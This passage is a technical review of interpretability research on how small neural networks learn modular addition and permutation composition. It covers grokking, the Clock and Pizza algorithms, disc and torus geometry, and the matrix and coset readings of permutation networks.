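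The initial size of the weights also matters. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) compared the loss on training and held-out examples at different overall weight sizes. Training loss is typically low over a wide range of sizes, giving an L-shaped curve, while held-out loss is low only in the middle, giving a U-shaped one. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples quickly, but its weights have to shrink before it generalises. The paper used this idea to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic tasks.

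The evidence on whether weight decay is necessary looks contradictory. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, meaning a technique that discourages memorisation. But Power and colleagues' division network generalised without weight decay, as did a modular addition network in Hwang and Park's *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026).

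But the conditions differed. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs and used all of that data for every update. Hwang and Park trained on 80% of the pairs, and more data makes generalisation easier. Power and colleagues based each update on a small random sample of the training data, which adds noise, and they found that some noise helped. They also tried a version of weight decay that pulled the weights towards their starting values instead of zero. It worked almost as well, so they concluded that a preference for small weights is only part of the explanation. Weight decay seems to push networks strongly towards the orderly solution, but other factors do too.

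Another explanation depends on how much the embeddings and other features change. He and colleagues mention research that describes grokking as a move from a "lazy" to a "rich" regime. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their random starting values, so the network fits its examples with features that are almost fixed. In the rich regime, the features themselves change, and a circle can form. Researchers can shift a network between the two regimes by multiplying its output by a constant. This explanation is compatible with the one based on weight size, since in both the network first reaches a nearby solution that memorises the examples and only later reorganises.

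### How a network ends up with particular frequencies

Neither explanation accounts for which frequencies a network uses. These differed among the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained, and when the modulus is prime, nothing in the full addition table favors one frequency over another.

He and colleagues trace the choice of frequency to the random starting weights. Each neuron's weights initially contain a little of every frequency. The input and output phases are also random, and at some frequencies the output phase starts closer to double the input phase, the relationship found in trained neurons.

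He and colleagues prove that, within a neuron, the frequency with the largest starting size and the smallest phase mismatch grows exponentially faster than the rest during training, until it is practically the only one left. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the winner depends on the random starting values. Liu and colleagues had seen a hint of something similar in their transformer. When they plotted its untrained embeddings along the main directions of the trained ones, some of the later structure was already there.

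The mechanism explains why each neuron responds to a single frequency and how that frequency is selected. He and colleagues worked it out mainly for networks trained on the complete table, where memorising isn't a problem. For networks trained on only part of the table, they describe a disturbed version of the same competition, during which the network memorises its examples. The network then generalises in two stages, as weight decay removes leftover noise and reduces the features to a few clean waves.

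### Does generalisation come before the geometry?

Contrary to the usual account, Hwang and Park report that a network trained on modular addition generalises first and forms a tidy geometry afterwards. They divide training into three stages: memorisation, "symmetry acquisition" and "geometric organisation". The network reaches perfect accuracy on held-out pairs in the second stage. This seems to contradict Nanda and colleagues, who used the same design and the same share of training pairs but found that the circuit forms well before accuracy jumps.

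Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss depends on the waves in the network's output. Hwang and Park looked at PCA plots of the embeddings and counted the directions that each account for more than 1% of the variation. A circle can contribute to the answers while most of the variation in the embeddings comes from other things, in which case a plot of the main directions will look disordered.

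Nanda and colleagues' data on the embeddings support this reading. The concentration of the embeddings in a few frequencies rose sharply only in the cleanup phase, when the held-out loss also dropped. In Liu and colleagues' transformer, the variation of the embeddings spread over more and more directions until the network generalised, and became concentrated in a few only afterwards. Hwang and Park note that the geometry can arise near the end of symmetry acquisition, but that it usually becomes visible only when the embeddings have fewer dimensions.

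The three sets of results therefore fit a single sequence. The network gradually comes to rely on waves at a few frequencies, then accuracy on held-out pairs jumps, and then the embeddings lose their remaining clutter until a plot shows a clean circle. The network generalises before the plot is clean, but probably after it has started to add on circles. Measuring restricted loss and the shape of the embeddings in the same runs would test this directly.

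Researchers disagree more deeply about causes. Hwang and Park accept that earlier explanations, including small weights and the "circuit efficiency" proposed by Varma and colleagues (2023), account for a tendency towards compact representations, but say these do not explain why the representation takes one specific form. They argue that the form reflects the symmetries of the task. For addition, these are commutativity, a + b = b + a, and associativity, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Hwang and Park measured how much a network's predictions for the two sides of each equation differed. In 20 runs for each task, networks generalised reliably once this difference fell below a certain level, although the boundary was not perfectly sharp.

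This correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because any network that adds correctly must satisfy both equations. The falling difference may be little more than another measure of accuracy. Taking the larger of two numbers is also commutative and associative, so the symmetries alone don't identify addition, and the network still needs the training examples to learn the right operation.

Hwang and Park provide better evidence from an intervention in training. Networks penalised for breaking the symmetries reached perfect accuracy sooner than networks trained with penalties that directly encouraged simple geometry. In a network without weight decay, the symmetry penalty made generalisation up to 100 times faster.

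But the penalty may also provide extra information. If a + b is in the training set, requiring the same answer for b + a effectively adds another example. When the training set contains 30% of all ordered pairs, about 51% of pairs are either in it or the reverse of one that is. Power and colleagues' results suggest that this much extra data would shorten the delay considerably by itself.

Hwang and Park also prove that the two symmetries lead to a closed loop that winds through several circles. The proof begins by placing the numbers on a line whose ends are joined, so it assumes a loop and can't explain how a network arrives at one. They are right, though, that weight decay alone does not determine a shape, because it favours the smallest weights that fit the data, and which weights fit depends on the structure of the operation.

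### Delay without geometry, and geometry without delay

Grokking and geometry are less closely connected than the arithmetic experiments suggest. The network trained by He and colleagues formed clean waves even though it trained on the complete table, which left no held-out pairs for late generalisation. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the gap between training and held-out loss disappeared and both fell sharply together.

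Liu and colleagues also removed the delay without adding data. With strong dropout, which switches off random units during training, their transformer generalised in under 1,000 updates. They attribute grokking to poorly chosen training settings, which let the decoder memorise the examples before the embeddings become organised. On this view, generalisation depends on the geometry.

Delayed generalisation can also happen where there is no comparable geometry to discover. Musat's two-weight model has no embeddings, yet it fits its one example after about ten steps and takes a few hundred to learn addition. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that is not a neural network. They also induced it in arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant dimensions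 to the input. They suggest that grokking may be possible in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity.

A late jump in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has found a circle. The delay in modular arithmetic also doesn't seem to depend on backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, since He and colleagues cite work by Mallinar and colleagues (2024) on grokking the same task in models that do not use it.

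## Do differently built networks find the same geometry?

Two networks can arrange numbers in the same kind of circle but use it differently to add. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. In the other, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so the layer could only mix its inputs in equal shares. Both networks learned to add and arranged their embeddings in circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two used different algorithms, and named these Clock and Pizza.

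The result mattered because many researchers hope for universality, the idea that networks trained on similar data arrive at similar internal solutions. Without it, researchers who take one network apart learn little about others.

### Adding angles and finding a slice

Clock is the angle addition that Nanda and colleagues described, which gives a candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings, which gives their midpoint, inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°, so their midpoint lies towards 3 o'clock, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction, half of the way out, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. Pairs that add up to 7 have their midpoints on a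 line turned by 15°, and so on. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, and the network only has to determine which slice contains the midpoint.

It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle. A midpoint at 90° gives 180°, the position of 6. A midpoint at 270° gives 540°, which is the same position after a full turn. Neurons can double an angle approximately without multiplying their inputs, because two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 2 and 4, the average cosine is 0 and the average sine is 0.87, so the first coordinate of the new point is 0 − 0.87 = −0.87. A similar expression, turned by 45°, gives 0 for the second coordinate. The new point, (−0.87, 0), is at 180°, the position of 6. Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling in their trained network on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes*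 later explained how the neurons do it, describing the computation as an approximate integral.

The new point is as far from the centre as the midpoint was, so Pizza's score contains an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other. On the clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre. The pairs 2 and 8 and 3 and 9 have the same midpoint, although the three correct sums are 8, 10 and 12. Every candidate answer therefore scores zero, and the network can't choose between them. Clock still gets 1 + 7 right, because 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8.

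Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and for these the network has to rely on its other frequencies. The Pizza network also had an extra circle at twice the frequency of each of its three main ones. On a clock, doubling the frequency puts 1 and 7 on the same spot, at 60°. That is directly across from 240°, the usual position of 8, so a negative weight is enough to point to 8. Zhong and colleagues found this arrangement in all three extra circles but judged that the circles contributed little to the final predictions.

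### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas by keeping only one circle of the embeddings at a time. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary network reached 100%.

For the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from each isolated circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The formulas differ by a single factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in logits that followed the Pizza formula exactly. The 75% therefore doesn't mean that the network was three quarters Clock.

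They also devised two measures that can sort networks automatically. One, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In Pizza, the logit depends only on the average of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either has the same effect, and the score is 100%. In Clock, the network multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The constant-attention network scored 99.4% and the ordinary network 33.4%.

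Even 33.4% is higher than pure Clock would give. Differentiating the Clock formula gives a similarity of cos(w(a − b)) for each pair, which averages zero over all pairs. The ordinary network therefore seems to have been a mixture, although Zhong and colleagues used it as their typical example of Clock.

Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread of those logits over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit, as in Pizza, while a value near 1 means the difference has little influence. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

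To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks in which attention was partly constant and partly free. As they gave attention more freedom, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched only when attention had more freedom, probably because width adds neurons, which can carry out Pizza, but does little to make attention better at multiplying. Some networks fell in between and may have used Clock at some frequencies and Pizza at others.

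These comparisons left out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the other embeddings formed a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues when it calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, but those percentages suggest that this description is too strong.

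The test may also have been too strict. It required each of the four main directions of variation in the embeddings to fit a single wave almost perfectly. A network with two perfect circles of equal size could fail, because PCA may return directions that mix the two.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for agreement at a more abstract level. They studied both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, as well as networks without attention, with one to four layers. They argue that all of these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

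The theorem splits a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller moduli, provided these share no factors. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock can be worked out from the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Dividing 8 and 6 by 3 leaves 2 and 0, so the answer must leave 2, which makes it 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves 0 and 2, so the answer must again leave 2, which makes it 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

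Circles can do the same thing. At frequency 4, the hours fall on only three spots, and 2, 5, 8 and 11 share one. At frequency 3, they fall on four spots, and 2, 6 and 10 share one. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group, and the answer is the only hour in both groups.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, so no circle puts two numbers on the same spot. The approximate version groups numbers that are close together on the circle instead. The Pizza network's frequencies included 17 and 3. At frequency 17, the numbers closest to 10 are 3 and 17, followed by 55 and 24. At frequency 3, they are 49 and 30, followed by 29 and 50. If the answer is close to 10 on both circles, it must be 10, because no other number is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an approximate coset, after the mathematical name for a group like 2, 5, 8 and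 11.

They originally expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus has factors. Modulo 66, the networks were biased toward frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups. But they often learned only one such frequency alongside several that don't, and the neurons behaved much the same at all of them.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their proof treats the network's output as a sum of equally weighted cosines at random frequencies. With five frequencies modulo 59, it implies at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other candidate by more than a tenth of the maximum score. If the modulus is a hundred times larger, nine frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically in trained networks of all three kinds.

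The one large exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no embeddings, which used every possible frequency. The number of possible frequencies is half the modulus, rounded down. Adding embeddings or another layer reduced the number used to a handful. This explains why He and colleagues' network used every frequency and Nanda and colleagues' network used only a few. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the change happens.

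The approximate theorem fits so many networks partly because its definition is broad. McCracken and colleagues say in their proof that any neuron that follows a wave satisfies it. The comparison with remainders is also loose for a prime modulus. The exact theorem needs both remainders to identify a number, whereas a single circle modulo 59 already gives every number a different place, and extra circles only increase the correct answer's margin over the others. The evidence for the waves themselves is the more substantial finding. Across many training settings, the networks usually kept their accuracy when the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves.

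Clock and Pizza could still differ under this account. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the same features.

### Disc and torus

In December 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and their colleagues went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and argued that the Clock circuit does not occur in practice. They downloaded the two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and looked at the total input to each neuron before ReLU. For the frequency they displayed from each model, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points for all pairs (a, b) filled the disc of midpoints that Pizza uses. The disc was present in the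 Clock model too.

Another network concatenated the embeddings, placing them side by side instead of adding them. Here the variation was spread almost equally over four directions, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A position on a torus consists of two angles, one around the ring and one around the tube, so it can record a and b separately.

The paper's main theorem explains the two shapes through the phases of the neurons. It assumes that the input to each neuron is the sum of one wave in a and one in b, both at the same frequency:

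cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ equals ψ in every neuron of the group, the input can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Only the two sums in brackets depend on a and b. They are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the group of neurons encodes only the pair's place on the disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the sums no longer appear in every neuron, and the group preserves cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which are the coordinates of a point on the torus. Clock's point, (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))), cannot appear under this assumption because it requires products of waves in a and b.

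Whether φ and ψ can differ depends on how the network is built:

| Design | What reaches the first-layer neurons | Shape at one frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | the sum of the embeddings | disc |
| Constant attention (Pizza) | a mix of the embeddings in equal shares | disc |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | a mix with weights that depend on a and b | mostly disc |
| Concatenation | both embeddings, each with its own weights | torus |

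When a network adds the embeddings first, as in the network He and colleagues used, each neuron applies the same weights to both numbers, so the phases must be equal. Attention favors equal phases without forcing them, because each head processes both numbers with the same weights before mixing them. In hundreds of trained networks, the phases in both attention designs were nearly equal, with some spread. Any spread adds the other two dimensions, so the real shapes lie between a disc and a torus, much closer to the disc. The first three designs therefore agree partly because of how they were built, and the network that could treat its inputs differently learned a different shape.

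The case against Clock is weakest where it assumes that neurons receive no products, since Clock consists of products. The 99% figure supports this assumption for the released Clock model, but it measures variation, not influence on the answer. The paper also reports that a few first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention do respond to a + b, and it describes attention as a weak way of combining the inputs non-linearly. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that attention supplied the products at only two of their network's five frequencies.

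The older measures give a similar result. When the researchers recomputed gradient symmetry for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, the two attention designs overlapped, and neither gradient symmetry nor distance irrelevance was always enough to distinguish them. But their distributions of gradient symmetry were 0.78 apart on a statistical scale, compared with 1.35 between the concatenating design and constant attention, and 1.24 between the concatenating design and ordinary attention. For distance irrelevance, the gap between the attention designs was only 0.21. The paper concludes that the two are very close under all metrics, although its table labels the difference in gradient symmetry "very strong". Zhong and colleagues were wrong to treat the two designs as cleanly separate, but they had measured a real difference in how the outputs depend on the embeddings.

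*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter paper by the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), describes the result more cautiously. It reports that both designs contain both patterns, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like combinations of a and b in later layers and in the logits. Any network that adds correctly must combine the two numbers by the time it reaches the logits, so the designs are bound to look more alike there. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the combining happens before the first neurons.

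The assumption that weights follow a smooth cosine may not hold everywhere either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks without attention learn input weights close to a square wave, which jumps between two values. A square wave is a sum of several frequencies, so two or four coordinates can describe such a network only approximately. The output phase was still the sum of the two input phases, as expected. If the input phases are equal, this sum is the doubled phase that He and colleagues found.

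*On the geometry and topology of representations* reconciles the disc with the torus by pointing out that the disc is a projection of the torus, as a shadow is of a solid object. Adding the torus's two cosine coordinates together, and its two sine coordinates together, reduces four coordinates to two. The paper therefore suggests that networks may always learn either one universal shape or a projection of it.

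That is a loose standard of sameness, because a projection can discard information that the task needs. On a 12-hour clock at frequency 1, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus, but both fall on the centre of the disc, so the network cannot recover their different sums, 8 and 10, from that position. Keeping only cos wa and sin wa is also a projection of the torus, and it leaves a circle for a and no information about b.

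## What do networks learn when the problem is combining permutations?

Two rotations of a circle give the same result in either order. That suits addition, where 8 + 6 equals 6 + 8, but not shuffling, where order can matter. Suppose three cards lie in the order A B C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, while swapping the last two and then the first two gives C A B. A network that learns to combine shuffles therefore needs a representation that isn't built from circles alone.

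Two research teams trained the same small network design to combine permutations. One concluded that the network multiplies matrices, and the other concluded that it sorts permutations into classes. A third team later found that both descriptions fit the individual neurons, but that neither explains how the neurons work together.

### Permutations, groups and cosets

A permutation rearranges objects among a fixed set of places. There are 6 permutations of three objects, 120 of five and 720 of six. Doing one permutation and then another gives a third, doing nothing counts as a permutation, and every permutation has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set a group if it has an associative operation with these properties. The hours on a clock also form a group under addition. Below, ab means doing a first and then b.

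A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. With three cards, doing nothing and swapping the last two are the two permutations that leave the first card in place. Combining them never moves the first card, so they form a subgroup. Following each with a swap of places 1 and 2 gives the two permutations that move the first card to place 2, and following each with a swap of places 1 and 3 gives the two that move it to place 3. These two sets and the subgroup itself are the subgroup's cosets, and together they contain all six permutations. On a clock, the hours 12, 3, 6 and 9 form a subgroup, and adding 2 to each gives the coset 2, 5, 8 and 11.

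Doing the extra swap first instead of last sorts the permutations differently, by which card ends up in place 1. A subgroup of permutations can therefore have two kinds of coset, left and right. In clock arithmetic the two kinds are the same, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

Permutations are also either even or odd. Any permutation can be made by a series of swaps, and the number of swaps can vary, but for a given permutation it is always even or always odd. The even permutations form a subgroup, and the odd ones form its only other coset.

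### Matrices that combine like permutations

Mathematicians use the word "representation" in a narrower sense than researchers who study neural networks. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices:

ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b)

The circle is the simplest case. Each hour k corresponds to a rotation, whose matrix has the rows (cos wk, −sin wk) and (sin wk, cos wk). Multiplying the matrices for a and b applies the trigonometric identities behind the Fourier multiplication that Nanda and colleagues found. Each frequency w gives a different representation.

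For three cards, an equilateral triangle with a card at each corner replaces the circle. Every permutation of the cards is then a turn or a flip that puts the triangle back on its own outline, and can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. Four cards fit the corners of a tetrahedron in the same way, with 3 × 3 matrices. Five cards need five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the resulting 4 × 4 matrices make up the standard representation.

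These representations are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates do split, because shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates. Removing that constant part leaves the 2 × 2 matrices of the triangle. The permutations of five objects have seven irreducible representations, with matrices of up to 6 × 6. One of them, the sign, assigns the number 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

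### The matrix reading

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use such matrices to combine elements of any finite group. In their account, the embeddings store ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab), and the output weights give each candidate c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the matrix that changes nothing, so the right answer, c = ab, gets the highest score. A rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so on a circle the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score from Fourier multiplication.

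In the standard representation for five objects, a permutation's trace is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 5 − 1 = 4. The closest wrong answers differ from it by a single swap, which leaves three objects in place, so they score 3 − 1 = 2.

The main network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed had 128 ReLU neurons, 120 logits and a separate embedding for each of the two permutations. Of the seven irreducible representations, it used the sign and the standard representation. A weighted sum of the traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings could hold 120 independent quantities but contained only 17, the sign and the 16 entries of the standard representation's matrices.

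The neurons fell into the same two groups, with 119 for the standard representation and seven for the sign (the other two were never active). The researchers could recover the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons' activity. When they removed the standard representation's ρ(ab) from that activity, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that results from giving all candidates equal probability. Removing the parts of the activity that depended on only one input had no effect.

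This is strong evidence that the neurons contain ρ(ab) and that the answers depend on it, but weaker evidence that the neurons compute ρ(ab) by multiplying matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out that step explicitly only for one-dimensional representations, where the matrices are single numbers.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks from different random weights. Most used the sign and standard representations, some used others, and none used the six-dimensional one. Transformers and networks trained on six other groups also fitted the matrix account, but the representations they used varied. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks all follow the same principle but learn different features.

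### The coset reading

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same design for permutations of five and six objects. They noticed that a neuron's input from one of the two permutations being combined took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

The sign neuron is the simplest example. It receives 1 from an even left permutation and −1 from an odd one, and the opposite from the right permutation. ReLU then turns a negative sum into zero:

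| Left permutation | Right permutation | Sum | Activity | Combined permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |

The neuron is active in only one of the two cases in which the combined permutation is odd. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in the other case. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

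Parity cannot tell 120 permutations apart, so most neurons use other subgroups. One type of neuron detects whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. The left permutation moves object 1 to some place k, and the right permutation fills place 5 with whatever is in some place m. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if k and m are the same. The neuron compares them with these values:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
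|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the left permutation, if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value from the right permutation, if m is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the left permutation moves object 1 to place 2 and the right one moves the object in place 2 to place 5, the values are 2 and −2, which cancel. In general, the sum is zero exactly when the combined permutation is in the coset of permutations that move object 1 to place 5.

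However, the neuron is inactive when the sum is either zero or negative. Of the 25 combinations of k and m, five give zero, ten give a positive sum and ten a negative one. An active neuron therefore rules the coset out, but an inactive one does not settle whether the permutation is in it. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pairing of an object with a place, and knowing which of them contain a permutation is enough to identify it.

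Stander and colleagues checked every neuron against all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects, or all 1,455 subgroups for six objects. Across 228 networks, more than 99% of the neurons at least partly fitted the cosets of some subgroup, and most of these fitted almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects.

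They then changed the networks in ways that should either preserve or destroy the cancellation. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons did no harm, because values that cancel still cancel, but reversing only one ruined the network. Swapping the left and right embeddings also ruined it, as expected if they encode different cosets. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron active for every non-zero sum, reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Noise that tended to raise the neurons' inputs did more damage than noise that tended to lower them, probably because higher inputs activate neurons that should be inactive.

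### Why the readings diverged

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that their networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the sign. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix explanation fits cosets equally well, because candidates that share many cosets with ab also have a high trace.

Suppose a candidate c loses one point for every object that it moves to a different place from ab. Its score is then the number of matching objects minus five, while the trace in the standard representation is the number of matching objects minus one. The two differ by a constant, so they rank the candidates identically, with the same gaps between them. A close fit between the logits and the trace is therefore not evidence for one reading over the other.

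The same problem affects the 16 quantities in the embeddings. The 25 facts of the form "object 1 goes to place 5" determine the entries of the 4 × 4 matrix through weighted sums, and the matrix determines the facts. A researcher who looks for matrix entries in a network that sorts permutations into these cosets will therefore find them, and removing them will damage the network.

Stander and colleagues thought that some of their own evidence favoured cosets. Nothing in the matrix reading predicts that neurons should be constant on cosets, or that the absolute value should work better than ReLU. The first point is strong. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the second is not, and neither are the other interventions. They repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups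 are zero by itself and the whole group, so there are no useful cosets. The accuracies changed in the same directions:

| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Left and right embeddings swapped | 1% | 3.85% |
| Both signs reversed | 100% | 99.69% |
| One sign reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
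| Noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Had the interventions failed, that could have counted against the coset interpretation, but their success does little to support it over others. The comparison shows that these tests do not detect exact cosets, though it does not rule out the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues later proposed for modular addition.

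### How the two readings fit together

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. In many networks, they found neurons built around a small set of points that the matrices move only to one another's positions. For the standard representation of five objects, these are the five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. For four objects, Wu and colleagues extracted a tetrahedron directly from a network's weights.

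To get a neuron's input from the left permutation x, take one of the points, b, let the matrix ρ(x) act on it, and measure the result along a fixed direction a:

left input = bᵀρ(x)a

(The ᵀ means b is written as a row.) The five points have five positions along a, so the input has only five possible values, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. The neuron uses entries of a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that any list of weights with both properties must have this form.

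A complete set for the standard representation has 25 neurons, one for each pairing of an object with a place. When the neuron for object 1 and place 5 is active, object 1 does not go to place 5, and the neuron's output weights lower the scores of all candidates that move object 1 there. Each candidate moves each of the five objects to one place, so five neurons can lower its score.

For the right answer, the two inputs cancel in all five neurons, so there is no penalty. For a wrong answer, the left inputs to its five neurons are still 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in some order, and so are the right inputs. The five sums therefore add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the score. The smallest possible penalty is 2. This holds for every pair of permutations, so a complete set does not need extra neurons of opposite sign. The argument requires all 25 neurons to use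 the same direction a, because otherwise the sums need not add up to zero.

The number of points helps explain which representations networks learn most often. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks used the standard representation much more often than another with 4 × 4 matrices. The standard representation needs five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in the 50 networks, needs 20 points and 400 neurons.

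Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to use it to prove that a network is accurate. A computer program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others. It then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference for a pair of permutations, the real network must get that pair right. The margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so the program needs to calculate it only once. A full check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair.

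The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. In many of the failures, the explanation did not apply because the direction a varied from neuron to neuron or some of the 25 combinations were missing. Networks with varying directions also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution.

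A similar program based on the coset reading produced no guarantee for any network, though the reading could still be correct. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything the reading did not specify, including how strongly neurons respond outside the coset, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

### What training selects

The analyses above describe networks after training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow up their work on modular addition with *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, which proves how irreducible representations can emerge during training for any finite group.

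Each neuron has three lists of weights, for the left input, the right input and the output. A Fourier transform for groups splits each list into one matrix of coefficients per irreducible representation. Random weights contain some of every representation. According to the theorem, training leaves each neuron, with probability 1, with a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate if the two differ.

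The surviving matrices also have rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same row. For the standard representation, two lists of four numbers then determine all 16 coefficients. The output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. In modular addition, this reduces to the rule that the output phase is the sum of the input phases. Wu and colleagues had already observed rank-one, aligned weights in trained networks, although He and colleagues present the structure as newly identified. He and colleagues add the proof that training produces this structure.

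The proof treats training as a climb on a curved surface, where height measures how well a neuron's three lists of weights fit together. The climb can stop at other points, such as a mixture of two representations. He and colleagues show that these points are either unstable, so a small nudge moves training away from them, or reachable only from starting weights that have zero probability of occurring.

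The theorem depends on several simplifications:

- The network trains on the complete table, so the theorem does not address grokking.
- The neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU.
- Each list of weights has a fixed length, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps.
- The logits are so small that a simpler formula can replace the usual loss. With this formula, each neuron trains independently of the others.

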